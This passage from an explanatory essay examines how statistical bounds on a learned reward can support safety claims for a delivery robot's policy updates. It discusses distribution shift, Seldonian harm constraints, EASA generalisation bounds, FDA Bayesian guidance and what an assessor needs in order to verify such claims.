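None of this supports a claim about injury. The maker relies for that on a laser scanner that stops the robot when somebody comes too close. The robot travels at no more than 0.5 metres per second near people, so about 0.9 metres of clearance is enough. The evidence is the scanner's detection tests and the calculated failure rate of its parts.

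The scanner must be independent of the policy. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of such guards because a guard needs more assurance than the component it monitors. They also warn that a guard and a learned component can fail together if they use the same input. The scanner therefore needs its own sensor and computer, and the policy must not be able to override it.

An assessor can check that the injury claim doesn't depend on the bound by removing the bound from the case. If the claim keeps all its support, a mistake in the bound can let a ruder robot onto the route but can't disable the protection against hitting people. Harms that the scanner doesn't prevent need their own claims. One example is blocking a wheelchair ramp, which the scanner might cause by making the robot stop there.

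### Attacking the invented case

Suppose the assessor notices that the logs end in August and the release is in September, when a school on the route reopens. Children were involved in 2% of the logged encounters and will be involved in 15% of the new ones. Version 5 might be 0.014 better than version 4 with adults but 0.10 worse with children, perhaps because they move less predictably. In the logs, these differences average out to an improvement of 0.012. With the September mix, the average is

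0.85 × 0.014 − 0.15 × 0.10 = −0.003,

so version 5 would yield worse than version 4, although the original calculation contained no error.

The logs include 400 encounters with children. If the values of (w − 1) × G have a standard deviation of about 0.4 across encounters, the standard error for this group is 0.02. A difference of 0.10 would then be five standard errors, which a separate check of this group would easily detect. The maker could retrain the policy, or narrow its claim to hours when the school is closed and run version 4 the rest of the time.

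An assessor could also ask why the maker needs the bound at all, since the scanner handles injuries and a road trial would measure yielding directly. If scores vary by 0.25 between encounters, version 5 would need about 10,600 encounters of its own, or 53 days at 200 a day, for a comparison as precise as the one from the logs. Using the logs allows the comparison to be made before version 5 meets anyone, but this is a modest advantage for a slow robot with a reliable stopping function.

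### Four uses for a bound

The same calculation can support claims of very different strength.

| Use | Claim | Can the methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate for a road test | This version is worth trying next | Yes, even with a rough estimate |
| Setting alarm thresholds | An average below this level would be surprising | Yes, for what the score measures |
| Gating an update | The new version is no worse than the current one | Yes, for small changes, with a fixed floor |
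| Supporting an absolute safety claim | The robot injures people less often than a stated rate | No |

To choose which candidate policy to road-test, the maker needs only a ranking that is right more often than chance, not a confidence bound. A wrong choice mostly wastes test time, provided that people supervise the test and can stop the robot. Even a flawed learned reward can help with this choice, because the road test comes before any decision to deploy.

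Setting alarm thresholds is also a use that tolerates errors in the bound, because data from operation can show that the prediction was wrong. If version 4 averages 0.900, the invented case predicts at least 0.907 for version 5. If daily averages vary by 0.03 and the prediction is right, a 30-day average should fall below 0.898 less than 5% of the time. A lower average would suggest that one of the sub-claims is false. But an alarm based on the learned reward misses whatever the reward omits, so the maker should also count complaints and blocked ramps.

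Using a bound to decide whether to release an update is harder. Comparing the update with the current version helps, because errors in the reward matter only where the two behave differently, and the current version has a service record. The hard part is choosing the threshold. If the maker requires proof that the update is better, an equally good update will pass only 5% of the time. If the maker instead allows it to be up to 0.01 worse, and the standard error is 0.003, it will pass about 95% of the time.

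That tolerance can accumulate. If a maker ships 26 releases a year and each is 0.01 worse than the last, the average score could fall from 0.90 to 0.64 in a year, even if every claim was true. The maker can prevent this by also requiring every release to score above the same fixed floor, which is an option in the policy improvement method of Thomas and colleagues. The maker then has to keep the old reward for testing, because a retrained reward may use a different scale, which would change what the floor means.

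These methods cannot support an absolute claim about injury, because serious injuries are too rare and a learned return has no fixed relation to them. A manufacturer can make an absolute claim about common, visible events, such as failures to yield in staged encounters, but it only needs to count those failures across trials to do so.

### Bounding harms that people name

The weakest sub-claim in the invented case is that the score reflects good yielding. The main proposed repair is to keep the learned reward for training but bound harms that people have named. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed a general framework for this and called algorithms that follow it Seldonian.

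The user supplies a measure of harm, g, which is positive when a policy is unacceptable. The designer must then build an algorithm a that satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns. For policies, g is the average harm under the new policy minus the average harm under the current one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm therefore doesn't return a policy that makes the named harm more common. Like the earlier policy improvement method, it tests a single candidate on held-back data.

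The user only has to recognise the harm when it happens, not predict how any particular policy will behave. The delivery robot's maker might list failing to yield, entering the cycle lane and stopping on a ramp, and ask disabled residents to add to the list. With just these three harms, it would test each at about 1.7% to keep the total error level at 5%.

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose insulin doses before meals, and the harm they specified was low blood sugar, which can be fatal. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though the reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm returned no such policy in 200 trials, and could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

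The algorithm had no failures in 200 trials, which puts its error rate below about 1.5% for these simulated patients, at 95% confidence. The trials don't prove that the 5% limit holds elsewhere, because the algorithm relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that averages follow a bell curve. The team classes it as "quasi-Seldonian" for this reason.

Published work on the Seldonian framework acknowledges that it doesn't address harms the user never considered. If nobody lists blocked ramps as a harm, a Seldonian test gives wheelchair users no more protection than a bound on the learned reward does. But a resident can read a list of harms and see what is missing, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

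The guarantee is also only relative to the previous version. If version 4 blocks a ramp on a tenth of its trips, version 5 can do the same and still meet the guarantee. The bound also can't rule out rare harms, because logs without injuries give every candidate a reweighted injury count of zero.

Somebody also has to count the harms correctly. Suppose a camera system detects 90% of blocked ramps by day but only 10% at night. Version 4 blocks 100 ramps a month, all by day, and the system finds 90. Version 5 blocks 40 by day and 120 at night, and the system finds 36 + 12 = 48. The recorded count of the named harm falls by almost half, although the true number of blocked ramps has risen by 60%, from 100 to 160.

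### What aviation and medical regulators have accepted

No regulator is known to have accepted a bound on a learned reward, but two have worked with related evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied neural networks for aircraft in two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss maker of autonomous flight software. The projects covered a visual landing aid and a system that spots other aircraft.

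Part of this work concerned generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can perform on new examples than on those its developers used. For M possible networks and n independent examples, one simple version limits the difference in error rate to

√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network with a million 32-bit numbers has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings. Developers would need about 4.4 billion examples to guarantee, at 95% confidence, a difference of at most 5 percentage points for all of them. If the guarantee only has to cover a single finished network, about 600 fresh examples are enough.

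The test can be that small only if the developers didn't use its examples to choose the network. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, therefore want only one trained model to reach the final test. They say that developers must carefully control any testing of several models on the same data, because it could invalidate the guarantee. Developers must also check that the guarantee still holds on the aircraft's own hardware, and that the inputs in flight match the conditions defined during development.

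Both sides treated the bound as one part of a larger process. In a presentation on the first project, EASA called a generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of its approach to assuring learned systems. But EASA had accepted only a line of argument to develop and had not approved an aircraft component. The second report includes a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of future certification or approval.

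Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues were more sceptical in *MLEAP* (2024), a later study for EASA. They list misunderstood generalisation bounds among the common pitfalls in developing learned systems, because some of the measures behind them improve as real generalisation gets worse. They also identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but none of the tools they tested could isolate even a few of them. The robot maker faces the same problem with its sub-claim about logs, and would likewise need expert judgment as well as software.

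In November 2025, EASA moved from research to rulemaking by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA describes the aim as keeping the current level of safety. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover AI that assists people or works with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. A machine that steers itself among pedestrians has more autonomy than AI in either category.

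Medicine offers a closer precedent for posterior bounds. In 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices. It lets a company combine a new trial with prior information, such as earlier studies of a similar device, which can make the new trial smaller. The company should agree on the prior and the analysis with the FDA before the trial starts, and justify treating the earlier data as relevant.

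The FDA also asks for simulations of a Bayesian trial that show how often a device that doesn't work would pass. Ordinary trials are judged by the same error rate. The agency may accept a somewhat higher rate than usual if it has confidence in the prior. If it doesn't, it may ask the company to give the prior less weight.

The delivery robot's prior, worth 900 clean runs, shows why the simulations matter. Suppose the robot passes if, after 100 real runs, the posterior probability that its failure rate is below 1% is at least 95%. With this prior, it can fail up to four of those runs and still pass, so a robot with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 95% of the time.

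Another useful check in the FDA guidance is to calculate the probability of the claim from the prior alone. Here that probability is 99.99%, so the maker would have met the standard before the first run. The FDA advises against priors that already satisfy the criterion for success.

Even when a medical device maker uses a generous prior, it still tests the actual device in patients. A robot maker that combines off-policy evaluation with a posterior over rewards may have no data from running the new policy, so the FDA's conditions are best treated as a minimum for robots.

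### Does a precise number hide doubt?

The invented case has an exact limit, 0.007, and an exact confidence level, 95%. Neither figure accounts for the most serious doubts, which are that the logs may be unrepresentative and that the maker may have failed to record a test. A busy official could easily mistake 95% for the probability that version 5 is no worse than version 4.

Bloomfield and colleagues treat the two kinds of doubt separately. They attach the statistical confidence to the claim, list the other doubts as defeaters, and judge how much confidence is left. They describe the arithmetic for the last step as a research topic and expect the judgment to be qualitative in many cases.

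A crude method is to add up the chances of each thing that could be wrong. Suppose the assessor puts the chance that the logs are unrepresentative at 10%, that the score is misleading at 5%, and that there is some other mistake at 2%. With the 5% from the bound's 95% confidence level, the chance of at least one problem is at most 22%. That figure is rough, because the sum treats a confidence level as a probability, which it strictly isn't, and the 10% is a guess.

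Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% would reduce the total only from 22% to 18%, and would lower the limit on the improvement from 0.007 to 0.005. Comparing the logs with the school calendar might help more, because it might remove most of the 10%.

A maker can reply that vague language hides more than numbers do. If it wrote only that version 5 had been "extensively tested", the assessor would have nothing specific to dispute. To calculate a bound, the maker has to use a specific set of logs, reward and error level, and the assessor can ask about each. In the invented case, the assessor found the problem with the school because the maker had stated which 100 days the logs covered.

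The reply is convincing as long as the number and its assumptions stay together, but a figure from a safety case may reach a press release or a council meeting by itself. Thomas and colleagues point out that calling a policy safe, in their sense, describes what the data lead people to believe, not the policy itself. A careful maker would put the conditions in the claim by saying that on this route, in conditions like those of the 100 logged days, version 5 yields no worse on average than version 4. The assessor also needs to be able to redo the work, because the maker can't state assumptions that nobody noticed.

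### What an assessor would need to receive

The assessor needs every logged decision, with its time, the robot's observations, the action and the probability of that action. The logs should include the trips that the maker left out of its calculation, with the reasons for leaving them out. The logs may contain video of pedestrians, so she may have to examine them on the maker's premises. For a learned reward, she also needs the comparisons used to train it and a description of who made them.

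With the code and the frozen policies, the assessor can recalculate the bound from the raw logs and try different analysis choices. If the lower limit stays above zero when she drops any one week of data, the positive result does not depend on a single week. If a slight change to the cap on the weights makes the limit negative, the maker may have chosen the cap to get a positive limit.

For a posterior bound, the maker should state the prior, the source of any information in it, and the assumed model of how people make choices. The maker should also show the result under a sceptical prior and the result from the original prior with no data.

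The test plan has to be written before the test. It should specify the candidate, the measure, the error level, the result that counts as a pass, and when data collection ends. A date on the plan is weak evidence, because the maker could have looked at the logs before writing it. It would be safer for the assessor to hold the test logs and run the single test herself, much as the verifiers at York kept their plan from the developers.

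Finally, she needs a coverage test, which checks the maker's method on cases with known answers. Thomas and colleagues ran such a test with 100,000 trials on artificial data. The true mean was 100, so they could count how often each method's 95% lower limit exceeded it. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5% with small samples and approached it as the samples grew, while bootstrapping's stayed close to 5% throughout.

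For the robot, the assessor could build a simple simulated street, run version 5 there until she knows its true average, and then give the maker's code only logs from version 4. If the method's error rate is exactly 5%, 1,000 repetitions should produce about 50 limits that are too high, and the count should exceed 62 less than 5% of the time. If the error rate were 8%, the count would exceed 62 about 98% of the time.

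She should also include cases that deliberately break the assumptions, such as days with strongly correlated encounters, slightly wrong action probabilities, or a new version that is better with adults and worse with children. The method will fail on some of them, and the maker then has to show that the real route is not like those cases.
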